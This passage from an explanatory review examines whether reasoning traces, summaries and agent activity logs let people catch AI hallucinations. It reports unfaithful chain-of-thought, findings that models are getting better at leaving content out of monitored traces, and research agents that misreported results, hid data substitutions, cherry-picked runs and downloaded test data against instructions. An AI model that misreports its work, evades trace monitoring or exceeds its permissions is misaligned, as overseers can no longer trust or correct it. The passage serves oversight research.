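| 3. That leaves 240 − 80 = 160. | 3. Solution: 240 ÷ 3 = 80. |
| 4. Half of these patients reply, so the answer is 160 ÷ 2 = 80. | 4. Solution: 240 − 80 = 160, and 160 ÷ 2 = 80. |

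In the plain version, the false premise and the calculation that uses it are both in step 2, so a reader who compares each line with the problem should find the error there. In the other version, the false premise is in step 1 but the calculation is in step 3. A reader who knows that 80 is too many lost reminders might choose step 3, although its arithmetic is correct, and so fail the location test despite noticing the error. A plan could also help. For example, if the plan used "a quarter" and the solution then divided by three, the two would contradict each other.

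Lim and colleagues did not test this explanation, but another of their results suggests that people often noticed something wrong without working out what it was. Across all six formats, only 39% of those who found the faulty step also chose the right type of error from a list. For the plan format, none of the 12 people who found the step chose the right type.

### How far to trust the differences between formats

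The false-alarm rates of the plain and plan formats, 7.7% and 19.2%, differ by only three verdicts, which could easily be chance. The gap in how often people located the faulty step is more convincing. If we treat the verdicts as independent, the 95% intervals are about 78–99% for plain text and 37–76% for the plan format. But the verdicts for each format cover only six faulty solutions, so one or two errors that were unusually hard to locate could account for much of the gap.

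The kinds of problem with planted errors also differed between formats. Lim and colleagues planted errors in arithmetic and logic problems in all six formats, but in factual questions only in the series of smaller questions and the template format. The 95.5% for plain text therefore comes only from arithmetic and logic, and does not measure how well people find a false fact. If participants were spread evenly over the three kinds of problem, most of the sound plain-text solutions would have been factual, so the plain-text false-alarm rate would be hard to compare with that of the smaller questions. The comparison between the plain and plan formats is fairer, because both had planted errors in the same kinds of problem.

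The 60% location rate for answers without worked reasoning means little, because the task requires people to choose a step and these answers have no chain of steps to search. It does not measure the same skill as the 95.5% for plain text. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to this format.

### What kind of structure helps

Plain text was the worst display for Zhou and colleagues' students and the best format for Lim and colleagues' participants, but the two experiments changed different things. Zhou and colleagues kept the content of each solution and changed its layout. Lim and colleagues changed the instructions to the model, so the reasoning differed in wording, length and organisation. They also displayed every format as a list of steps, so their plain text already had one feature of the interactive displays.

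The results suggest that structure helps when it separates the steps and shows clearly where each number came from. In the clinic example, a graph would connect the 80 lost reminders to "a third", while the summary beside it would give "a quarter". Structure may hinder readers when it adds a plan or template that they must also check and match to the solution. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly, but a study of coding agents is consistent with it. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered 95% of questions about an agent's work correctly with a diagram that marked failed actions in red, compared with 76% using the ordinary logs.

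People's preferences are a poor guide to which structures help. When Lim and colleagues asked which format was most helpful overall for evaluating AI output, the plan format beat plain text by 13 votes to 11, even though people found the faulty step far more often with plain text. Answers to more specific questions were a better guide. Sixteen people chose plain text as the easiest format for detecting faulty steps, more than chose any other. For locating them, most votes went to the smaller-questions format and plain text, which had the two highest location rates.

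One possible reason for the mismatch is that people value a format that makes the reasoning easier to follow, even if it does not make errors easier to find. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) turned traces from DeepSeek R1 into interactive diagrams and tested them on 18 people. Seventeen preferred a diagram to the raw text, and people summarised the model's strategy better with the diagrams. But 17 judged the answer correctly with the raw text, compared with 17 and 16 with the two kinds of diagram. The problems were so easy that the diagrams had almost no room to improve these judgements, so the study cannot rule out that diagrams help people catch errors.

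### From short solutions to real traces

Traces from reasoning models can be far longer than the solutions in these experiments. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) split 13 traces into 2,030 sentences, an average of 156 each. The students in Zhou and colleagues' study spent about 12 seconds on each step of plain text. At 12 seconds per sentence, reading an average trace would take about half an hour.

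Long traces are also harder to follow. Nine experienced users surveyed by Chen, Sritharan and colleagues complained of repetition, abrupt jumps and self-corrections that made it hard to connect conclusions to their premises. A model may also correct a mistake 20 sentences after making it, so a reader who finds the mistake has not necessarily found anything wrong with the answer.

Software could direct readers to suspicious steps. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues built a tool that checks factual claims against web searches and tests whether each step follows from earlier ones. It caught 80% of the faulty sentences in the 13 traces, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty, so readers would still have to judge each flag. Sixteen people who tried the tool rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. The study did not measure whether the tool helped them find more errors, and people's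 preferences did not match their performance elsewhere, which is a reason not to rely on such ratings.

Real reasoning may also contain more of the errors that people tend to miss. Park and colleagues examined explanations from six models that work with images and text. Missing steps were the most common fault and the one their participants noticed least often. Zhou and colleagues included missing steps among their nine error types, but found no significant difference between the displays for missing steps either.

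## Is the displayed reasoning a true record?

In the experiments with planted errors, the mistake was on the screen by design, but a real trace may not contain the mistake. A trace can expose a hallucination only if the cause of the error appears in it, the product shows that part to the user, and the user reads it correctly. In the hospital example, the agent has to write that its figure is a guess, the product has to display that remark, and the user has to connect it to the 18% in the report.

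### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers often test faithfulness by giving a model a multiple-choice question with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model then chooses B, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 this way in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), the models acknowledged the influence of some types of hint as little as 25% of the time.

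Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary test questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then yes again when asked whether it is shorter, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not completely faithful.

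Young repeated the hint test on 12 models that anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1, using 498 questions and six types of hint. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Software then searched the trace and the final answer separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
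| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The words appeared in 88% of the traces but only 33% of the answers. For gpt-oss-120b, they appeared in 93% of the traces and in none of the 819 answers. Someone who reads only the finished output will therefore often miss an influence that appears in the trace.

The 88% probably overstates how often traces disclose the hint's influence. Words on the list such as "source" and "pattern" can appear in a long trace for other reasons, and a trace can mention a hint without giving it as a reason for the answer. Traces are also longer than answers, so they are more likely to contain a listed word. But the search missed hints that the model paraphrased, and some of the answers would have been wrong without any hint, so there was no influence to disclose. Young notes that the choice of classification method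 alone can change measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

### Planting a thought in the trace

Even when a trace mentions a reason, the reason may not have affected the answer. A model could settle on an answer early and then write reasoning that doesn't affect it. Young cites a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues that found signs of this in models' internal activity.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether the content of a trace can change the answer. They asked for 50 different lists, each of which almost always includes a particular item. For example, a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century almost always includes Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the model's trace that gave either a plausible or an extreme reason to leave the item out, and let the model continue as if it had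 written the sentence itself. The plausible reason for omitting Einstein was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name, and the extreme reason was hatred of humans.

Three models produced 15,000 lists without an inserted sentence and 30,000 with one. The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing and counted how often they gave the reason in the inserted sentence.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
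|---|---|---|---|
| Item listed, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item listed, plausible reason inserted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Item listed, extreme reason inserted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Reply gave the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |
| Reply gave the extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |

The inserted sentences clearly changed the answers, but the extreme reason appeared in only 8% of replies on average, and the plausible one in 40%. Many replies gave an unrelated reason instead, such as that Einstein overshadows other scientists.

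This is evidence against post-hoc explanations, not against reasoning traces. The real cause was in the trace because the researchers had put it there, and the later explanation left it out. A user who wants to know where the hospital report's 18% came from should therefore read the trace if possible, because asking the agent may only produce another plausible story.

The disclosure rates may be too low. The paper states in one place that the researchers asked the question only when the item was missing, and in another that they asked it after all 30,000 lists. If they asked it after every list, some of the questions were about an omission that had not happened. If none of the replies to those questions gave the inserted reason, DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible reasons would be 63% among the lists that did omit the item. For extreme reasons, no model's rate would exceed about 20%.

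The experiment also does not show that an ordinary trace contains everything that influenced the answer. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) edited traces that had led to hallucinated answers, but the edits reversed the hallucination in only 22.5% of cases. An inserted thought can steer a model, but an error that a reader finds in a trace may not have caused the wrong answer.

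### Reasoning that models do not write down

A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may leave a reader little to check. The AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models easier to oversee are weakening. Some are weakening faster than expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

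The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) cites AISI figures on how well models solve maths problems without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. If a model makes a mistake in this unwritten work, the trace cannot show where it went wrong.

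Astra also writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable*. OpenAI told Mills that this was not intentional.

The trend may continue as models improve. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues found that models that learn to predict text better in initial training are also better at reasoning without writing it down. Further training, by reinforcement learning or on text written by other models, can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect measures of how easily people can monitor a model, but they still expect monitoring to become harder as models become more capable.

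Models have become better at controlling what appears in their reasoning traces. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described this poor control as reassuring for safety. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still struggled to keep it out of traces that ran to tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI's finding applies only to tests with explicit instructions, and that the report has no data on how often models omit such content in ordinary use.

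The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that makes traces more informative about a model's later behaviour. The method substantially restored this quality in models whose traces the researchers had deliberately made less informative, and improved it in models they had not altered. All of this research mainly concerns catching harmful AI behaviour, so it does not show how often a trace would reveal an invented reference or a guessed figure.

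### What an unfaithful trace can still reveal

A trace can help a reader even if it does not show how the model reached its answer. It may contain a false statement that the reader can check, or a note that a figure is a guess. Young cites a similar 2025 argument by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, that unfaithful reasoning can still be informative.

A study by Lu and colleagues gives some idea of how much a trace can reveal. The researchers asked reasoning models questions about the technical standards that govern the internet, so they could check each claim against a fixed set of documents. Some of the questions contained planted falsehoods. The table compares traces that led to correct answers with traces that led to hallucinations. A token is a word or part of a word.

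| Average per trace | Correct answer | Hallucination, sound question | Hallucination, question with falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 1,029 | 1,409 | 1,173 |
| Claims | 36.8 | 52.7 | 38.7 |
| False claims | 0.25 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Hedging words, such as "perhaps" | 16.9 | 37.1 | 25.7 |

False claims were far more common in the traces behind hallucinated answers than in those behind correct ones. If a reader checked five claims from a trace at random, the chance of finding at least one false claim would be about 3% for a correct answer, 50% for a hallucinated answer to a sound question, and 63% for a hallucinated answer to a question that contained falsehoods. Checking a few claims could therefore help a reader judge whether an answer was hallucinated, even if the trace did not show how the model reached it.

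Hedging is a much weaker warning sign than a specific admission that a number is a guess. Traces behind hallucinations contained more hedging words, partly because they were longer. Per 1,000 tokens, traces with correct answers contained 16 hedging words, compared with 26 and 22 in the two hallucination groups. A reader who treated every "perhaps" as a warning would flag every trace.

The contrast between sound and hallucinated answers is probably less clear in practice. Lu and colleagues kept only questions that produced consistent results over repeated attempts, which removed many borderline cases. A false claim in a trace also does not always reach the answer. In hallucinated answers to sound questions, the models later corrected 42% of the false claims they had introduced themselves and rejected another 13%. The reader also needs the knowledge to check the claims and enough time to do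 so, which is 15 minutes for five claims at three minutes each.

### What users see

Readers can use these clues only if the product displays them. People who run an open model such as DeepSeek-R1 can read its full trace, but the developers of leading commercial models generally keep full traces private. Hao and colleagues excluded closed models for this reason. Most people who see any reasoning in a commercial product see a summary.

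A summary has to omit most of a long trace. The summaries in the exam-problem experiment had fewer than 250 words. If one of them included all 37 hedging words from an average trace in Lu and colleagues' first hallucination group, at least one word in seven would be a hedge. A good summary could replace them with one sentence about the model's uncertainty over a particular figure. But the model writing the summary would have to treat that uncertainty as more important than the rest of the trace.

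A summary can also easily omit failed attempts, such as the crash in the hospital example, because they are not part of the argument for the answer. Since a model writes the summary, it can contain new hallucinations. None of these studies compared commercial summaries with the full traces, so they do not show how often summaries leave out an admission or a failure.

If a summary contains no warning, that is therefore only weak evidence that the trace contains none. This matters because, in the logic-problem experiment, summaries raised trust without improving performance. An activity log avoids part of the problem because it records events rather than thoughts.

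### How people read a trace

Users who see the full trace may still misunderstand how the model used it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier step a later one depends on. They collected 30 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on grade-school maths problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new version had a different meaning, they concluded that the later sentence depended on the deleted one.

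Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions about these traces. Each question showed a target sentence and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which affected the target. To help participants identify that sentence, the researchers also showed how the target would change without it.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. No one scored above 48%, and thinking longer did not improve their results. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time.

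One example suggests why the task was so hard. The problem asks how far James runs in total if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence in the trace is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model continues with "So first, maybe I should find" instead of the target sentence. The earlier sentence that repeats the distance is a natural choice, but deleting it has no effect, perhaps because the problem itself still gives the distance.

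The experiment therefore tests what leads a model to write a sentence at a given point, which may differ from what logically supports that sentence. Deleting one sentence also cannot show that a step depends on a fact if the fact appears elsewhere. The results varied greatly by model, with 38% correct for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen3-32B, which is below chance. With only 50 questions, a few unusual ones could account for much of this difference.

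Levy and colleagues conclude that people should not assume reasoning text accurately explains how a model works. Their evidence supports this, at least for these two models, but it does not show that people misunderstand plain statements in a trace. A reader who sees "The script stopped with an error" can look for the missing result without knowing how that sentence affected the next one in the trace. The models also solved all of these problems correctly, so the experiment did not test whether people can find errors.

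### Step-by-step reasoning and automated detectors

Some software looks for hallucinations without interpreting the trace. One method uses the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, since a low probability for the chosen answer can indicate an error. In tests by Steyvers and colleagues, these probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers much better than people did.

Step-by-step reasoning makes this signal less reliable. Cheng, Su and colleagues gave small open models multiple-choice questions with and without an instruction to reason step by step (*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, 2025). They used the same discrimination measure as Steyvers and colleagues, on which guessing scores 0.5.

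| Model and test | Accuracy without → with steps | Discrimination without → with steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, science questions | 90.5% → 97.7% | 0.86 → 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, common sense | 90.2% → 95.0% | 0.80 → 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, academic subjects | 80.8% → 91.6% | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B, science questions | 67.4% → 87.9% | 0.78 → 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B, common sense | 59.3% → 72.4% | 0.73 → 0.68 |
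| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B, academic subjects | 54.6% → 77.4% | 0.72 → 0.64 |

The models made fewer mistakes with step-by-step reasoning, but the remaining mistakes were harder to detect. After writing out an argument, a model tends to assign a high probability to its conclusion even when the conclusion is wrong. In one example, a model answered that the Earth is closest to the Sun in summer (the correct answer is early January). A detector gave this answer a high hallucination score when the model answered without reasoning, but only an average score when the model gave the same answer after reasoning about the Earth's orbit. Detectors may also have become worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones partly because reasoning corrects the easiest errors and leaves the harder ones.

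The effect varied in further tests with factual questions and news summaries. Detectors that compare several answers to the same question were more robust than those that use the model's internal signals or its own estimate of its certainty. Lu and colleagues' best method for long traces reached 79% accuracy but took days of computation, and the alternatives scored below 0.55 for discrimination, close to guessing.

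A reader can still benefit from step-by-step reasoning despite the weaker signal. Suppose that Llama answers 1,000 science questions and a detector wrongly flags 10% of its correct answers. If the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width, the detector would miss about 38 wrong answers without reasoning and about 14 with it. But the flags would be less reliable with reasoning, because only 9% of flagged answers would be wrong, compared with about 39% without it. A reader who checked every flag would find that most were false alarms.

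## What the activity log of a research agent reveals

A reasoning trace may omit what produced an answer. An activity log can record events whether or not the model mentions them, so it can expose errors such as the hidden crash in the hospital example if a person or program finds the relevant entry.

### What a log contains

There is no standard format. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the agent can add to its records during a run but not change earlier entries. They include:

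- plans, saved before the experiments that use them
- a timeline of events, with every instruction from a person or a supervising agent
- each claim, with its evidence and a note on whether it is exploratory
- every call to an outside service such as a language model, with the reply and the cost
- a digital fingerprint of each file, which changes if anyone alters the file
- a script that recalculates the reported numbers, tables and figures without using AI

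*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that works in rounds, each testing one hypothesis. After each task in a round, the system saves the agents' conversations, the results so far and the draft report. It also keeps a version history of the code, data and figures, so a reviewer can see the project as it stood at any step and compare it with the next.

A model writes some parts of a research agent's activity log, such as plans and summaries, and these can be wrong. Commands, error messages and output files are stronger evidence because they come from the software.

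### Tracing one figure from paper to log

An agent's paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method. Fidelity measures how closely a result matches its target, and 1 is a perfect match. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, found that the number belonged to something else. A reader with the agent's files could discover this in three steps:

1. Search the result files for a value that rounds to 0.9992. One entry reads "final_fid = 0.99920".
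2. Find out which run produced that entry. It was a run of the baseline, the method that the paper compared with its own.
3. Compare the entry with the claim. The number is real, but it is the other method's score.

To correct the paper, someone would also have to find the fidelity recorded for the proposed method. A reader with only the paper would have no reason to look, because 0.9992 is a plausible score for either method.

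The paper came from *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test in which nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. An AI judge with access to the agents' files decided that 114 of the 135 submissions were not honest accounts of the work. Most often, these submissions claimed work the agent had never done, described methods that did not match the code, or gave numbers that contradicted the records. One submission claimed 400 rounds of training where the log recorded 320. But the total depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different AI model regrade 30 submissions, it passed 12, twice as many as the first judge had.

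The researchers checked 256 of the numbers in the papers by hand. Of these, 211 were results and most of the rest were settings. They traced 158 of the results to the right entry. Another 47 were misattributed, meaning they appeared in the files only as something else, and 6 did not appear at all. After the researchers weighted the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers, misattributed results made up 81% of the unsupported ones. One paper gave 1.57 as a measure of extra quantum operations, but the only match in the files was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. Misattributed numbers are hallucinations because the evidence does not support the claims, but the agents did not fabricate them.

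This does not show that agents rarely invent things, because the sample left out whole numbers and so could not include a false claim about 400 rounds of training or ten repeated runs. Some of the six missing numbers may also have a real source. An agent could have calculated them while writing and never saved them, or taken them from earlier papers.

### Why finding the number is not enough

Searching the files for a number is a poor test of whether it is right, because most of the unsupported numbers were somewhere in the files. In the two samples Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked by hand, a simple search found matches for 87% and 95% of the unsupported results. They also searched for values they had deliberately made wrong and found matches for 88% of them.

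They tried two better methods. The first was a program that accepts a number only if the words around it in the paper match the labels on the entry, and if slightly different numbers do not match equally well. The second was a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the passage in the paper and the three best matches from the files. Treating every number that a method did not accept as flagged gives these rates:

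| Method | Unsupported results flagged (H) | Supported results flagged (F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 87% | 51% | 1.1 |
| Language model | 64% | 5% | 2.0 |

The language model was better than the program at telling supported from unsupported results, but it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted 7. The program accepted fewer largely because it flagged results too readily, so its flags are weak evidence that a result is unsupported. Its approvals are more useful, since 78 of the 85 results it accepted were supported. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest accepting the results the program approves and using the language model to sort the rest for a person to review.

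### Substituted data and discarded runs

A paper can also omit choices that change what its results mean. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two systems that can take a research project from an idea to a finished paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They looked for four methodological failings:

- inappropriate benchmark selection, or testing a method on datasets that make it look good
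- data leakage, or letting the test data influence the training
- metric misuse, or choosing the measure that gives the most flattering result
- post-hoc selection bias, or trying several versions and reporting the one with the best test score

The researchers invented a task so that the systems could not have seen it before. The task was to decide whether a sequence of coloured shapes satisfies a hidden rule. To test for leakage, they reversed 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data. A method that had learned the rule perfectly should score about 80% or 70% respectively, so a much higher score would suggest something was wrong.

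Neither system trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% to 100% in four of its 20 runs after using only part of the data or creating its own. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs, and recorded in its log that it created a dataset to speed up training or prototyping. The papers from Agent Laboratory's two runs didn't disclose the substitution, so readers would have believed that the scores came from the full original dataset.

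Both systems also showed post-hoc selection bias. Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection component five candidate runs, ranked by their results in training and validation (the checks made during development). They then swapped the test scores so that the worst candidate had the best score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate before the swap but chose it 49% of the time afterward. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. Choosing the best of many test scores exaggerates how well a method works, because some scores are high by luck. Readers may not be able to detect this from a paper that presents only the chosen run, but a full log also contains the runs that were rejected.

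The evidence for the other failings was mixed. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of the datasets it chose were from the easiest group, compared with 18% when it could not. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four datasets on the list, whatever their difficulty. The researchers found no deliberate misuse of metrics, though the order of the metrics in the instructions affected which ones the systems reported.

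### Auditing with and without the log

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI auditor could detect the four failings. For each failing, they assembled 200 cases from the systems' research projects, half of which had it. The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received rules for what to look for. Its average accuracy was 51% when it saw only the paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74% when it also saw the logs and code. The experiment included no human auditors, so it does not show how well people would use the same material.

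The researchers also report F1, which combines precision with the detection rate, H:

F1 = 2 × precision × H / (precision + H)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Given the logs and code, for example, the auditor flagged 83% of the projects with data leakage (its recall) and 22% of those without it. Half of the projects had leakage, so its precision was 83/(83 + 22), or 79%, and its F1 was 0.81. Flagging every project would give a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.67. A high F1 means less in a test where many projects have the failing than in one where few do.

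The table shows each measure with the paper alone, then with the logs and code. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates.

| Failing | Accuracy | H | F | F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% → 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% | 0.61 → 0.76 | 0.4 → 1.3 |
| Data leakage | 45.5% → 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% | 0.46 → 0.81 | −0.2 → 1.7 |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% → 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% | 0.45 → 0.74 | −0.1 → 1.3 |
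| Post-hoc selection bias | 53.5% → 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% | 0.41 → 0.69 | 0.2 → 1.1 |
| Overall | 51.4% → 74.0% | 47% → 78% | 44% → 30% | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.1 → 1.3 |

With the logs and code, the auditor caught more failings of every type. Its false-alarm rate fell for all but post-hoc selection bias, where it barely changed, so the auditor was not just flagging problems more readily. The gain was largest for data leakage, perhaps because the code shows directly how an agent divided its data.

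In practice, the gain could be smaller. The systems produced few or no natural examples of some failings, so the researchers planted them. For data leakage, they changed the code and then edited the logs to match, which guaranteed there was evidence to find. They also don't report results for the logs alone or the code alone, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

If the four verdicts were independent, an auditor with these rates would also raise at least one false alarm on 77% of papers with none of the four failings. But Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, and newer ones have done much better with a well-organised log.

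### Evidence that is present but hard to find

Queen and colleagues compared the logs of three systems that had each built a program to classify variable stars (stars whose brightness changes). The systems were the team's own DiscoveryAgent, an AI research system called Kosmos, and a general coding agent. The team took 50 claims from each system's final report and used a language model to plant errors in 25 of them. Some errors inflated a number or removed a caveat, and others described a validation step that had never happened. They repeated this with five different selections of claims.

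The auditor labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only "misrepresented" counted as a flag. The strongest auditor, GPT-5.6-Sol, had an F1 of 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's log. If its precision and detection rate were equal, it caught about 24 of the 25 errors and raised about one false alarm. It scored lower with the logs of Kosmos and the coding agent. Two weaker versions of GPT-5.6 did almost as well as Sol with DiscoveryAgent's log, but fell further behind it with the other two logs.

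Without a log, Sol's F1 was only 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent's claims, 0.135 for Kosmos's and 0.315 for the coding agent's. A score of 0.268 implies that it caught about 15–18% of the errors, assuming its flags were at least as accurate as guesses. It did not necessarily judge the other errors to be correct claims, because it could also answer "uncertain", which is sensible when there is no evidence to check.

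Some errors escaped the auditor even though the log contained the evidence. Queen and colleagues give four examples:

| Log | Planted error | Audits that caught it | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos | Data coverage in one band of light raised from 44.3% to 58.7% | 3 of 6 | In a separate output that the dataset summary only pointed to |
| Kosmos | Confusion between two rare types of star lowered from 43% to 34% | 5 of 9 | Inside the output of a notebook, not in the main results table |
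| Coding agent | A warning removed, that the same data had served to choose the model and to evaluate it | 0 of 3 | Scattered across separate experiments |
| Coding agent | Scores for rare types of star inflated | 7 of 9 | In several summaries that mixed results from different versions of the model |

An auditor can therefore miss an error even when the log is complete. They are more likely to find the evidence if the log keeps each result with the run that produced it and any warnings about it. In the study of coding agents mentioned earlier, people also understood an agent's work better from a diagram that marked failed actions than from ordinary logs.

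The effect of organisation is less certain. The three systems produced different claims, so the planted errors differed too. To check whether DiscoveryAgent's errors were easier, Queen and colleagues had other language models rate the errors' difficulty. The auditor still caught more of DiscoveryAgent's errors when difficulty was similar. But the comparison covers one task and one log from each system, and the logs differed in content as well as organisation. The researchers had also designed DiscoveryAgent's log for this kind of auditing.

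### Human reviewers with an AI assistant

In a small experiment reported in the same paper, eight people each had one hour to find errors in an AI-written paper about predicting the effects of mutations in proteins. The researchers had planted 36 errors, leaving out any that would be easy or almost impossible to find in that time. Four reviewers received the paper and the code. The other four also received the log and an AI assistant that could search all of this material and answer questions about it.

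| | Paper and code | Paper, code, log and AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Detection rate | 0.7% | 9.7% |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The second group found 14 times as many planted errors, but the log may not be the reason. The researchers barred the first group from using any AI tools, while the second group had an AI assistant as well as the log. An assistant with only the paper and code might have found many of the errors, because some contradicted the code. Separating the two effects would require a third group with the assistant but no log, and ideally a fourth with the log but no assistant. The automated audits avoid this problem by using the same auditor with and without a log, but they do not measure how much a log helps a person.

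The ratio of 14 is also very imprecise, because the first group found only one planted error in total. The second group's advantage did not come only from making more reports, since a much larger share of its reports matched planted errors. Reports that matched no planted error may have been false alarms or real flaws that nobody planted.

Even with the log and the assistant, reviewers missed about 90% of the planted errors, while the automated auditor missed very few in the star reports. The two tests used different errors, papers and tasks. The auditor had to give a verdict on each of 50 numbered claims, while the reviewers had to decide what to ask about in a full paper, and the assistant could not help with claims they didn't ask it to check.

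Reviewers also need to check the assistant. In one session, the assistant reported a numerical error, but the reviewer pointed to a figure in the paper that suggested otherwise. The assistant acknowledged that it had confused two quantities and withdrew the claim.

The auditing also uncovered a serious error that nobody had planted. DiscoveryAgent had downloaded some of the test data for the protein task, against its instructions. An audit agent traced DiscoveryAgent's stored predictions back to the download and identified the round in which it happened. The researchers restored the project to an earlier point, blocked access to the data and repeated the later rounds.

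### Requiring logs from authors

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every paper by an AI scientist system, and audit them for methodological flaws. The peer-reviewed version of their study, *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026), also concludes that the manuscript alone is not enough. The audit results support this, but the evidence in the Kosmos and coding-agent logs is scattered, which suggests that reviewers could struggle to use the logs if journals only required authors to submit everything.

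A shorter record might be easier to check than a full log. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) points out that journals ask researchers whether they used AI, but not which choices it influenced. He proposes a short record, kept during the work, that would let others check those choices. Readers would still have to trust that it included the important ones.

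Linking each number to its source would make a full log easier to use. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project in which research agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. Such a link saves reviewers the search, but they must still check that the file comes from the right run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest having software copy results from the files into the paper instead of letting the agent retype them. They expect this to prevent most of the misattributions they found.

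### What no log can show

If a paper matches its log perfectly, the agent reported its work accurately, but the work itself may still be unsound. In a genetics project, DiscoveryAgent had to group paralogs, related genes that arose when one gene was copied. It grouped them by the first letters of their names, so all genes starting with "CD" counted as one family. A reader could find this rule in the log, but would need to know genetics to recognise that it made no biological sense.

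A log can also be incomplete. If a number is missing from the log, the agent may have invented it or calculated it without saving the result. An agent or user who can edit the log could also remove a failed run. Luo and colleagues' edited logs show how someone can make a log match altered code. Append-only records and file fingerprints make later changes easier to detect, but they cannot recover an event that was never logged. It is therefore safer for software outside the agent's control to keep the log.

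A log also cannot establish why an agent misreported something. The files showed that the fidelity of 0.9992 belonged to the baseline, but they did not show whether the agent had confused two entries or misrepresented the result on purpose. The agent's explanation might not settle the question, because a model's account of its reasoning can differ from the reasoning it actually used.

For claims about earlier research, the log may show only that the agent opened an article, so a reader would still have to go to the article to check its findings.

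## What source links add, and when they mislead

A source link should make a claim about earlier research easy to check, but it exposes a false claim only if several steps succeed. Suppose the hospital report had linked a source for its claim that text reminders cut missed appointments by 18%. The table shows what could go wrong.

| Step | How it could fail |
|---|---|
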